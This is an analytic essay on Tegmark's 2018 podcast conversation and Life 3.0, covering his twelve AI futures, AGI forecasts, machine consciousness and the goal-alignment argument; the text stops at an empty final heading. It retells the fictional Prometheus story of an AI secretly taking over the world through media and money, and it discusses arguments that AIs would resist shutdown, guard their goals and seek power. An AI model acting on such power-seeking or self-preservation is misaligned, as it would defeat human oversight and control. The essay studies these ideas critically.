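# Max Tegmark on Life 3.0 and the future of AI in Lex Fridman's first podcast episode (2018)

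## The book, its twelve futures and the 2018 conversation

Episode 1 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Max Tegmark*, is an 83-minute conversation from 2018 about where artificial intelligence could lead and how people might steer it. Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who worked on cosmology for about 25 years before turning to studying intelligence. Fridman was then a researcher at MIT. In August 2017 Tegmark had published *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a bestseller about what could happen to people, and eventually to the universe, if machines become more intelligent than humans. He also leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit he co-founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks from technology. FLI later campaigned to halt the development of superintelligence.

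Fridman recorded the conversation for MIT course 6.S099, on artificial general intelligence. The course ran in January 2018 and took an engineering approach to human-level intelligence. Tenenbaum (2018), in *MIT AGI*, for instance, drew on the study of the human mind for ideas about machines that can model the world. Summify's *Lex Fridman* page lists the video of the Tegmark conversation under 19 April 2018, and the audio came out as a podcast on 26 August, according to My Podcast Data's *Lex Fridman Podcast* page. Fridman recommends the book's chapter on goals, and he and Tegmark talk at length about goals and consciousness. They never go through the twelve futures that make up the book's fifth chapter, so the account of them below draws on the book and FLI's material on it.

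### Three stages of life

Tegmark sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. He calls the body "hardware" and knowledge and skills "software". In Life 1.0, evolution sets both. He gave the example of bacteria, which learn nothing during their lifetimes, in Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, an interview for an Arizona State University podcast. Humans are Life 2.0 because their bodies still come from evolution but they can add to their software, as Tegmark, a native Swedish speaker, did when he learned English. Life 3.0 could redesign its body as well.

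Tegmark (2017) opens with a fictional case of this last stage, a short story about a secret group inside a technology company. The group, called the Omega Team, builds an AI named Prometheus and makes it exceptionally good at one thing, programming AI systems. The team switches it on at nine on a Friday morning. Prometheus finishes its first redesign of itself by ten, and by nightfall the team is running version 10.0. Prometheus then does small online tasks, earning more than two dollars for every dollar spent on rented computing, until its income reaches about a million dollars a day, the most the team can take without drawing attention. The team moves on to animated films, which bring in over $100 million a day within three months. Within two years, engineers who do not know whom they work for are using Prometheus's reports to build much better computer hardware, which the team uses only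 to upgrade Prometheus. By then Prometheus has designed both its own software and its own hardware.

In the story, the Omegas also buy and build news channels, win trust with good reporting, and then use the channels for persuasion. Parties using the team's slogans win elections in one country after another. A charitable alliance funded by the Omegas' companies gradually takes over the work of governments, and a single group ends up running the planet. Most people feel their lives are improving, and almost nobody knows who is in charge.

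Two other terms describe what a machine can do, whether or not it can rebuild itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a human. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. Prometheus is neither when the Omegas first switch it on, because it lags far behind people in social skills and other areas. It becomes superintelligent later, by improving itself and then learning whatever else it needs.

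### Twelve futures

In the fifth chapter of *Life 3.0*, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years", Tegmark describes twelve long-run outcomes, some with superintelligence and some without. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarized each one in a sentence or two for FLI's website. The table below follows those summaries and groups the outcomes by what happens to superintelligence. In these scenarios, cyborgs are people who have merged with machines, and uploads are human minds that run on computers.

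| Superintelligence | Scenario | Who holds power | What becomes of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alongside humans | Libertarian utopia | No single party; property rights keep the peace | They live among cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
| | Benevolent dictator | The AI, openly and with strict rules | They live under its rules, and most approve |
| | Gatekeeper | The AI, but only to stop anyone building a second superintelligence | They have robot helpers slightly less clever than themselves; technology never advances past a fixed point |
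| | Protector god | The AI, from hiding | They feel in control of their lives, and many doubt that the AI exists |
| Humans confine it | Enslaved god | The people who control the AI | They gain enormous wealth and technology, for good or ill |
| Displaces humans | Conquerors | The AI | They die, by a method they do not even understand |
| | Descendants | The AIs | They die out gradually, proud of their successors |
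| | Zookeeper | The AI | Some survive, feel like zoo animals and lament their fate |
| Nobody builds it | Egalitarian utopia | No owners; property no longer exists | They live among cyborgs and uploads on a guaranteed income |
| | 1984 | A human-led surveillance state | They live under a ban on certain kinds of AI research |
| | Reversion | People in a society like that of the Amish | They give up modern technology |
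| | Self-destruction | Nobody | They kill themselves off by other means, such as nuclear war or engineered disease |

The egalitarian utopia is in the last group because Conn lists humans, cyborgs and uploads as its inhabitants, but no superintelligence. The zookeeper scenario is not in the first group because only some humans remain and they no longer have any say in what happens, though it arguably could be, since humans and the AI both exist.

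Several of the futures come in pairs that share an outcome but differ in how people feel about it. Conquerors and descendants both end with machines and no humans, but in descendants people leave willingly, like parents whose child goes on to do what they only dreamed of. The benevolent dictator and the zookeeper both rule living humans, and in Conn's account they differ mainly in whether those humans like it. The protector god raises another puzzle, since its subjects are happy partly because they are wrong about who runs their world. Which future in a pair a reader prefers shows something about what they value, such as survival alone, consent or knowing the truth.

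The enslaved god is the future closest to the opening story. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet and run the programs it writes inside a sealed virtual computer, whose memory they wipe after each task. The outcome then depends on the people who control Prometheus. The Omegas mean well, at least by their own account, but the same arrangement would serve a tyrant just as well, and the public in the story has no way of telling whether the people in control mean well.

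Tegmark wanted readers to choose among the futures, and he ended the chapter with a section titled "What Do You Want?" In the book's online questionnaire, *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked people whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, what a future civilisation should strive for and which of the twelve futures they preferred. The posted tally covers the first 14,866 respondents. They were self-selected visitors to a page that promoted the book, so even a lopsided result would show only what an interested audience thought. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) is a better guide to the views of the wider public. It reports a national survey of 2,000 American adults, a majority of whom opposed developing human-level AI until it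 is proven safe and controllable.

Frank Rose, who reviewed *Life 3.0* for the Wall Street Journal, called it lucid and engaging but thought its invitation to choose a future was noble and naive. He complained that the survey's website was full of promotional material, and warned readers that many computer scientists fiercely rejected the idea of a superintelligence running amok. Publishers Weekly also liked the book but noted that Tegmark calls for research on keeping control of superintelligent machines while granting that controlling them will be almost impossible. The tension is real, but a problem can be very hard and still worth working on, and this one doesn't arise in four of the twelve futures because superintelligence is never built.

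The economist Robin Hanson criticised the book's premise in a 2017 review titled "Tegmark's Book of Foom". "Foom" is slang for one AI system's sudden leap past the rest of the world, and Hanson objected that the book relies on such a leap without giving much reason to expect it. The opening story fits that description, and at least five of the eight futures that contain superintelligence have a single AI at the centre. However, the fourth chapter has a section on slow takeoffs and worlds with many competing powers, and the libertarian utopia contains several superintelligences.

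Tegmark generally answers such doubts by saying that the scenarios are meant to draw out preferences, not to forecast. The survey page says that asking what will happen treats the future as already settled, and that people should ask what they want and then try to create it. He repeated this on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he compared people who dwell on risks to a student who comes for career advice and can talk only about getting cancer or being run over by a truck. He said it would be better to start from where she wants to be and then look at the obstacles.

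This is a fair reply to anyone who complains that a given future is unlikely. It is a weaker reply to Hanson, because people can only choose among the options presented to them. If power ends up spread across thousands of firms, governments and AI systems, knowing whether they prefer a protector god or a benevolent dictator will do little to help them decide what to do. The reply also doesn't fully answer Rose's charge of naivety, since people can know what they want without having the means to bring it about.

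### Are we alone?

The questionnaire also asked whether life should spread into the cosmos, the question Tegmark thinks has the largest stakes. Fridman opened the conversation by asking whether intelligent life exists elsewhere in the universe. Tegmark guessed that nobody else in our universe has got as far as building telescopes. He used "our universe" to mean the observable part, the sphere from which light has had time to reach us in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang.

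He called this a minority view. When he asks lecture audiences, almost everyone believes in life elsewhere, on the grounds that there are so many galaxies. But a large number of planets settles nothing until it is multiplied by the chance that any one of them produces a technological civilisation, and nobody knows that chance. Call it *p*. If planets are spread evenly through space, with *n* of them per unit of volume, the expected number of civilisations within a distance *r* is

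N = (4/3)π *r*³ × *n* × *p*

The nearest neighbours should live at roughly the distance where N reaches 1. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, making *p* a thousand times smaller puts them ten times farther away. Tegmark expresses total ignorance about *p* by treating every power of ten as equally likely, whether 10⁻², 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Every power of ten for the distance is therefore equally likely too, whether 10¹⁶ metres (about a light-year), 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ or more. Nobody lives much closer than 10¹⁶ metres, because they would have found us or we would have noticed their engineering. Anyone beyond 10²⁶ metres is outside the observable universe. Only ten powers of ten lie between those limits, and the possible distances may extend far beyond the upper one.

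How far they extend depends entirely on the smallest value allowed for *p*. Tegmark estimates that the Milky Way has more than a billion Earth-like planets. With roughly a hundred billion galaxies, the observable universe would have about 10²⁰ such planets, so we are probably alone if *p* is below 10⁻²⁰ and probably have company if it is above. (Counting planets avoids the error that their clustering in galaxies introduces into the cube rule.) Suppose also that the absence of visitors rules out any *p* above 10⁻⁹, or about one civilisation per galaxy. If the lowest value allowed is 10⁻ᴸ, the chance that we are alone is (L − 20)/(L − 9). That chance is zero if the lowest value is 10⁻²⁰, one half if it is 10⁻³¹, and 88% if it is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Tegmark's "no" requires a lowest value well below 10⁻³¹, and he did not give one on the podcast.

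Tegmark mentioned the first ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in every living cell, as a possible hard step that could make *p* that small. If life had to begin with one particular chain of 100 units, each of four possible kinds, a random attempt would have about a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of success. But a vast number of attempts would occur on a young planet, and many different chains might have worked. Nobody knows how far these factors offset the low odds of each attempt. Life's beginning on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life began.

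Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord worked on the same problem in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", which appeared in June 2018, two months after the video. The paradox, which Tegmark also brought up, is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of other civilisations and the lack of any sign of them. Researchers usually approach it with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the rate at which stars form and the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced the usual single guess for each factor with a range that reflects how little scientists know. They found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe, in which case the lack of signs needs no special explanation. Their conclusion is much the same as the one Tegmark reached with his shortcut, but it is better supported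 because the low values come from stated uncertainty about particular steps, not from an unexplained range for one overall number. It still depends heavily on how improbable the origin of life might be.

Tegmark then said that somewhere between dead matter and a civilisation that settles the cosmos there seems to be a step that almost nothing gets past, which researchers call the great filter. If that step is an early one, such as the first ribosome, humanity has already passed it. If it comes later, many species reach our level and then something stops them, such as a war fought with their own advanced technology within a century of inventing it. Tegmark is delighted whenever NASA fails to find life on Mars, because a barren Mars suggests that the hard step came early.

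The filter also reveals a weakness in the argument that we are alone. Silence is evidence against civilisations that spread or build on a visible scale, but it is much weaker evidence against civilisations that build telescopes and then die within a hundred years, so it cannot by itself rule out a high *p*. Anyone who guesses that nobody else has ever built a telescope is already guessing that the filter lies behind us.

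### Why the stakes reach beyond Earth

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tegmark concluded that people should act as though the future of intelligent life depends on them, just in case it does. He thinks those who shrug at an accidental nuclear war because someone else out there will carry on are taking false comfort from *Star Trek*. His argument holds even if there is only a modest chance that humans are alone, because so much would be lost.

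Tegmark asked Fridman to imagine an Earth with no life except in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose residents planned to stay put and go extinct within a week. He said this is our present attitude on the cosmic scale. Life could flourish for billions of years, he said, and he offered to explain how to move the Earth to safety when the Sun grows too hot. Most of space looks as dead as the Sahara but could be full of life. Extinction would therefore prevent all later generations from existing, not only the next one. In Tegmark's view, this is why Elon Musk cares so much about AI safety and why people are wrong to see Musk as a doomsayer.

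Tegmark is enthusiastic about technology for the same reason. Without better technology, he argued, humanity will certainly go extinct, whether from an asteroid, a supervolcano or something else. AGI would also make travel to other galaxies far easier than most science-fiction writers have assumed. But such disasters are rare, and the future he describes lasts billions of years, so a century's delay would sacrifice very little of it compared with a fatal mistake, which would end it. The length of that future is therefore a much better argument for building such machines carefully than for building them soon.

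## How capable machines could become, how soon, and whether they would feel anything

The future Tegmark hopes for needs machines at least as capable as people, and he argues from physics that such machines are possible. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he described himself as a blob of quarks and electrons, the same kinds of particles as in the water bottle beside him. He said he is smarter than the bottle only because of the pattern in which his particles process information. He concluded that no law of physics stops people from building machines far more intelligent than themselves. He believes that consciousness also depends on pattern, and he calls the opposite view, that a mind needs carbon atoms, "carbon chauvinism".

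### What physics supports

The premise is well supported for intelligence. Nobody has found a special ingredient in the brain, and Tegmark's own work counts against one candidate, quantum computing. In a paper published in 2000, he calculated that random noise would destroy delicate quantum states in neurons within 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds. (The podcast transcript gives 10⁻²¹, slightly outside that range.) Thinking happens over thousandths or tenths of a second, so those states would vanish long before they could contribute to a thought.

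A machine can be physically possible but too hard for anyone to build. Tegmark pointed out that computing the next five seconds of the water in a bottle would take a ridiculous amount of computing power, so copying a brain particle by particle is hopeless. Engineers need a simpler pattern that does the same job. He was encouraged by AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which plays superb chess with a single, very simple kind of artificial neuron, while the brain has dozens of kinds. He expects people to build AGI before they fully understand the brain, just as they built aeroplanes long before they could build a mechanical bird.

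With Henry Lin and David Rolnick, Tegmark had also studied why neural networks of modest size work. A black-and-white picture with a million pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, far too many for any network to store an answer for each. They argued that, given the laws of physics, the problems people care about are a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that networks happen to be able to handle that fraction with relatively few neurons. Having many layers also helps. About four artificial neurons can multiply two numbers, and multiplying a thousand numbers takes 999 such steps, so a deep network needs roughly 4,000 neurons. A network with one hidden layer needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ neurons for the same task, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This shows that a network of practical size can hold a useful skill, but it doesn't show that training will produce that skill.

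For consciousness, the premise is a philosophical assumption. Even a complete description of what every particle does in a brain in pain would not settle whether the same pattern in silicon would hurt. The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. His objection has little force against machine intelligence, because a simulated calculation still gives the right answer. But nobody knows whether simulating pain would also produce pain, so the objection has more force against machine experience.

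### A rising sea and three thresholds

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. This covers many different abilities, such as playing chess and investing, so no single number can measure intelligence. The definition doesn't require consciousness or a fear of death. He regards creativity as one aspect of intelligence, the ability to make an unexpected leap, and thinks people deny that machines can be creative partly out of vanity.

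Fridman brought up a picture from *Life 3.0* that Tegmark had adapted from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In it, human abilities form a landscape, where height represents how hard each one is for machines, and the sea rises as machines improve. The water covered arithmetic long ago, then chess and Go. Machines reach AGI when it covers all the land.

Tegmark thinks the biggest changes will come before machines are better than people at everything, including tasks like knitting. The first threshold is when machines do most jobs better than people, which removes much of the demand for human work. The second is when they become better at AI research. New software takes years to develop because people develop it, he said, but once Google can replace 40,000 engineers with 40,000 equivalent programs, the work could go much faster. Machines would then determine how fast AI and the rest of science advance.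 The third threshold, being better at everything, might follow quickly, since a machine that excels at AI programming and at learning in general could master anything else by studying it.

The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. If one round of research takes two years and each new generation of machines completes the next round in half the time, the rounds take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. But researchers spend part of each round waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If that wait takes up a fifth of the original round and better software cannot shorten it, even infinitely fast researchers would make the round only five times shorter. The second threshold could therefore bring either an explosion or a large, one-off gain in speed, depending on how much of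 the work requires more than thinking.

AI researchers are divided on the argument that AI that did nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median answer was an "even chance" that the argument is broadly correct. Yet the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

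### Forecasts in 2018 and in 2026

Tegmark told Fridman that their friend Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer, thought AGI was at least hundreds of years away, while perhaps half of AI researchers expected it within decades. Brooks was more careful in the dated predictions he posted in January 2018. He wrote that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog would not appear before 2048, and that one with a six-year-old's understanding of people would not appear in his lifetime, meaning before 2050. He was giving the earliest dates he thought possible rather than his best guesses. Later in 2018, in Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence*, he gave 2200 as the year by which AGI had even odds of arriving, so Tegmark was right that Brooks thought AGI was far off but overstated the time.

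The claim about other researchers is better supported. In the 2016 survey, the closest to the conversation, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Grace and colleagues found that this date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. But when they asked about machines that could do every occupation, the 2023 date was 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years. Because the forecasts depend so much on the wording of the question, they are weak evidence of when either milestone will be reached.

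Some forecasts are now much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI, which is close to Tegmark's second threshold. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which is close to his third.

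Their main evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, AI alone would speed up progress by only about 8%.

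The forecasters had not expected this result. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. The surprise is a good reason to revise the forecast, but also a reason not to put much trust in the model behind it. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had already brought one member's median estimate for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

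Ege Erdil, an AI researcher known for longer forecasts, puts his median for full automation at 2040. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's forecast has also become shorter. In an earlier interview with Patel, he thought that automating all remote work, a narrower goal, would take about another 30 years. His 2026 median is earlier than the date researchers as a group gave in 2016, and much earlier than Brooks's.

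### The Wiles test

Fridman read out the mathematician Andrew Wiles's description of the moment his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came together, and asked what it would take for an AI to have a moment like that. Tegmark addressed ability and experience separately. On ability, he said a machine that could independently come up with proofs at that level would be "probably quite close to AGI".

Many researchers also expected great mathematics to come late. In the preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward. The researchers surveyed expected machines to be better than humans at every task in 24 years. These answers are inconsistent, since solving such a problem is itself a task, but they show how far off a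 solution by AI seemed in 2023.

It took about three years. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how the company's model Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem from 1859, but greatly improved a related result. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a proof of Wiles's theorem that a computer can check from start to finish, which Claude had written in 11 days, largely on its own. Translating the proof was a huge feat, but Wiles had already found it. Then in November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026). This result easily meets Tegmark's standard of difficulty, although the shared credit makes it a less clear case of a machine working independently.

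The clearest case came on 2 December, when Anthropic released Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that transform one vector into another, as a rotation does. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator maps at least one line into itself, which lets mathematicians break the operator into simpler parts. They wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the kind of infinite-dimensional space used in quantum mechanics, similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

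*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. Claude built a sequence of operators from blocks that act on larger and larger finite spaces, and took the operator that the sequence approaches. It then assumed that this operator had an invariant subspace and derived a contradiction. Two mathematicians, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, had announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013 but withdrew it after others found a gap. Claude's five-page paper comes with a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, so Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*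 (2026) examined that separately and confirmed that it is.

An internal research model found the argument on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then checked it and helped improve the writing. Nine days earlier the model had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related, easier problem, and it changed how the blocks fit together. By any ordinary standard, a machine has now done what Tegmark described, even though it used earlier work. Wiles also built on other people's work, including Ken Ribet's proof that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves.

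The case for Tegmark's remark, and for AGI being close, is that other abilities are rising quickly too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When it was introduced in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. AI is also doing more AI research. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March.

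The same figures support the view that AI advanced faster in mathematics than in other work. A system that can settle famous open problems but falls short on most freelance projects is not close to doing every cognitive task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Google DeepMind said in October, according to Decrypt, that AI had not significantly sped up its progress and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how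 useful they are at work. Tegmark thought learning in general was half of what a machine would need to master everything else.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. A model can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the successes, whereas a client's idea of a good website is much harder to turn into a test. Moravec had placed theorem proving in the foothills of his landscape, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. The research group Epoch AI has made a similar point about more recent systems, which had difficulty with agency and common sense even as their reasoning improved.

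If "close" refers to ability, the second reading is better, because the proofs arrived while large gaps remained elsewhere. The remark also fits badly with Tegmark's own view that intelligence has no single scale, since a very high score in one ability is then weak evidence of high scores in others. If "close" refers to time, he may yet be right. The 2026 proofs would look like an excellent early warning if AGI arrived in 2028, but a poor one if it arrived on Erdil's date of 2040.

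### Three views of machine experience

Tegmark's second question was whether a machine that found such a proof would feel anything like Wiles's joy or would be a zombie, which behaves as if conscious but experiences nothing. He thinks people can build AGI without knowing the answer, but need to know it to make sure the result is good.

Tegmark described three camps on machine consciousness. One, in which he placed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that consciousness is the same thing as intelligence, so anything that acts conscious is conscious. Another, which he said includes many top AI researchers, holds that machines can never be conscious. He put himself in the third, with the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who think that some information processing is conscious and some is not. The best evidence for this view is the human brain, which regulates the heartbeat without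 any awareness and turns marks on a page into words without the reader noticing how. Tegmark compared consciousness to a chief executive who gets an email with the final answer.

Tegmark's summary of Dennett is unfair, because Dennett did not equate consciousness with intelligence. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he tied consciousness to a particular kind of organisation, in which many processes compete for influence over memory, speech and action. He also stressed that much clever behaviour, in animals and in people, involves no conscious understanding. Dennett could therefore have agreed that some information processing is conscious and some is not. He and Tegmark differ over whether anything would remain to be explained once science knew which processing was conscious. Dennett did deny that there is a separate "hard problem" of explaining experience once science has explained everything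 the brain does, and he thought the idea of a zombie was incoherent.

To show that experience matters, Tegmark asked Fridman to imagine an operation in which doctors give him a muscle relaxant so that he cannot move, he feels excruciating pain throughout, and a drug then erases his memory of it. He behaves just as he would under a normal anaesthetic, yet nobody would agree to the operation. This is a strong argument against judging consciousness by outward behaviour. It doesn't refute Dennett, though, because the brain of a patient in agony is doing something very different from the brain of an unconscious patient. To refute him, Tegmark would need two brains that do exactly the same things, with pain in only one of them, and the dispute is about whether that is possible.

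Tegmark also distrusts confident denials that others have feelings, because people have often made such claims when it suited them. They have said that animals feel no pain and that slaves did not mind their treatment. That history is a reason to investigate whether machines have feelings, but it doesn't show that any do. Wrongly treating machines as conscious would also do harm, since people might make real sacrifices for machines that cannot benefit.

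Tegmark's "absolutely worst nightmare" is the largest possible mistake of this kind. Machines spread through the cosmos and do remarkable things, and the last humans die out content, proud of the machines that succeed them, as in the Descendants scenario. But the machines experience no more than a tape recorder does. This is a nightmare for Tegmark because he believes the universe has meaning only because conscious beings give it some. On that view, a galaxy full of brilliant but unconscious machines is worth no more than an empty one, and the case for spreading life across space depends on solving the problem of consciousness, which he thinks scientists have avoided.

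He insists that it is a scientific problem, because a theory of consciousness can make testable predictions. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of two such theories in *Nature*, "Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness". Integrated information theory, which Tononi created, says that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and locates it in humans mainly towards the back of the brain. Global workspace theory says that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central part. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted. The researchers then showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity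 with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

The results conflicted with parts of both theories. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did, as integrated information theory predicted, but areas there did not stay synchronised with one another, which the theory also required. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, and the researchers mostly failed to find one. They could tell from prefrontal activity what kind of thing a person was looking at, but not some details the person could plainly see, such as which way a face was turned.

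The experiment supports Tegmark's claim that such theories are testable, at least in people, who can report what they see. Testing them is much harder in a machine that has learned from human writing how people talk about their feelings, because its reports would sound the same whether or not it felt anything. The two theories disagree about machines. Under workspace theory, software could be conscious if it broadcast information in the right way. Tononi and Koch argue that consciousness depends on a system's physical wiring, not the program it runs, so even a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary digital computer would experience almost nothing. Tegmark is in their camp, and if they are right, he has reason to fear that machines built like today's computers would bring about his nightmare, however intelligent they became.

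## Why a machine's goals matter, and whose values it should have

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tegmark said that people should worry about a very competent machine whose goals differ from theirs, rather than one that suddenly turns evil, as bad science fiction teaches them to fear. Such a machine could do harm without feeling anything. He argued that people usually build machines to achieve something, such as winning at chess or driving safely, and that a very intelligent machine given an open-ended goal will break it down into subgoals. Staying in working order is almost always one of them, and acquiring resources is often another. Some subgoals will conflict with what people want, and the more capable side will get its way.

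### Where subgoals come from

Tegmark did not think machines would automatically have a survival instinct, which animals have because evolution weeded out those without one. He joked that a mind that backed itself up every five minutes would lose only five minutes of experience in a plane crash. But a machine can behave much as if it had the instinct when it has to survive to reach its goal. Tegmark imagined sending a robot out to buy food and cook an Italian dinner. If someone mugged the robot on the way and tried to break it, it would have a reason to run away or defend itself, even without a fear of death, because a broken robot can't cook.

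Making dinner is a modest goal, and the robot needs no more resources once the meal is ready. In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) instead described a superintelligence whose only goal is to play Go as well as possible. More computing power would always help it, so it would be rational for it to turn the Solar System into a giant computer, regardless of what happened to the people living there.

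On the podcast, Tegmark illustrated a conflict of goals with a kind of rhinoceros that humans had recently driven to extinction. Humans did this because they were more intelligent and had other goals, not because they hated rhinos. As a hopeful example, he said that when he and Fridman were two years old, their parents were much more intelligent than they were, and it worked out because their parents' goals were aligned with theirs. But evolution made most parents care about their children, and nothing comparable makes machines care about people.

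Because Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, the more capable side wins almost by definition when both sides start level. But a chess master who starts with only a king and two pawns can lose to a beginner, and people start with an advantage over machines because they control the power stations and data centres. They lose that advantage as they put machines in charge of more infrastructure, which Tegmark expected them to do.

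Tegmark credited the subgoal argument to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect themselves, protect their goals from modification and try to acquire resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made two claims. The first is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. The second is that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom thought that software might care less about its own survival than about its goal, since a copy with the same goal could still achieve it.

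### Would machines really seek power?

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He argues that to show that machines threaten humanity, one must show that they would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would accept a permanent catastrophe for humans to get it.

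He also disputes a mathematical version of the argument, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 and which rests on counting options. Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or carry on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be the one it values most, shutting down is best for only one goal in ten. Thorstad asks what would happen if engineers replaced the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the machine could count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland had 100 states, entering it would be best for about 92% of goals by the same count. If one replies that a sensible machine would see all those states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what a machine will do, and it cannot show that machines will resist shutdown either.

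Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replied to a 2024 version of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney models ignorance about a machine's goals by picking them at random, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. However, the claim is often little use for prediction, because it may be impossible to tell which option brings more power without knowing the goal. Money might give more power to an agent that wants to build something, while allies might give more to one that wants to change a law. The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it prefers. The argument is therefore stronger for the superintelligence Tegmark had in mind than for an ordinary robot on an errand.

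Tarsney's reply does not refute the bank example. A goal picked at random is unlikely to include scruples, but companies do not pick goals at random, and they try to train scruples into their machines. Thorstad holds back because of the other things he values, and whether a machine would do the same depends on what it values. This is why Tegmark called value alignment the number one problem to solve.

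### Understanding, adopting and retaining goals

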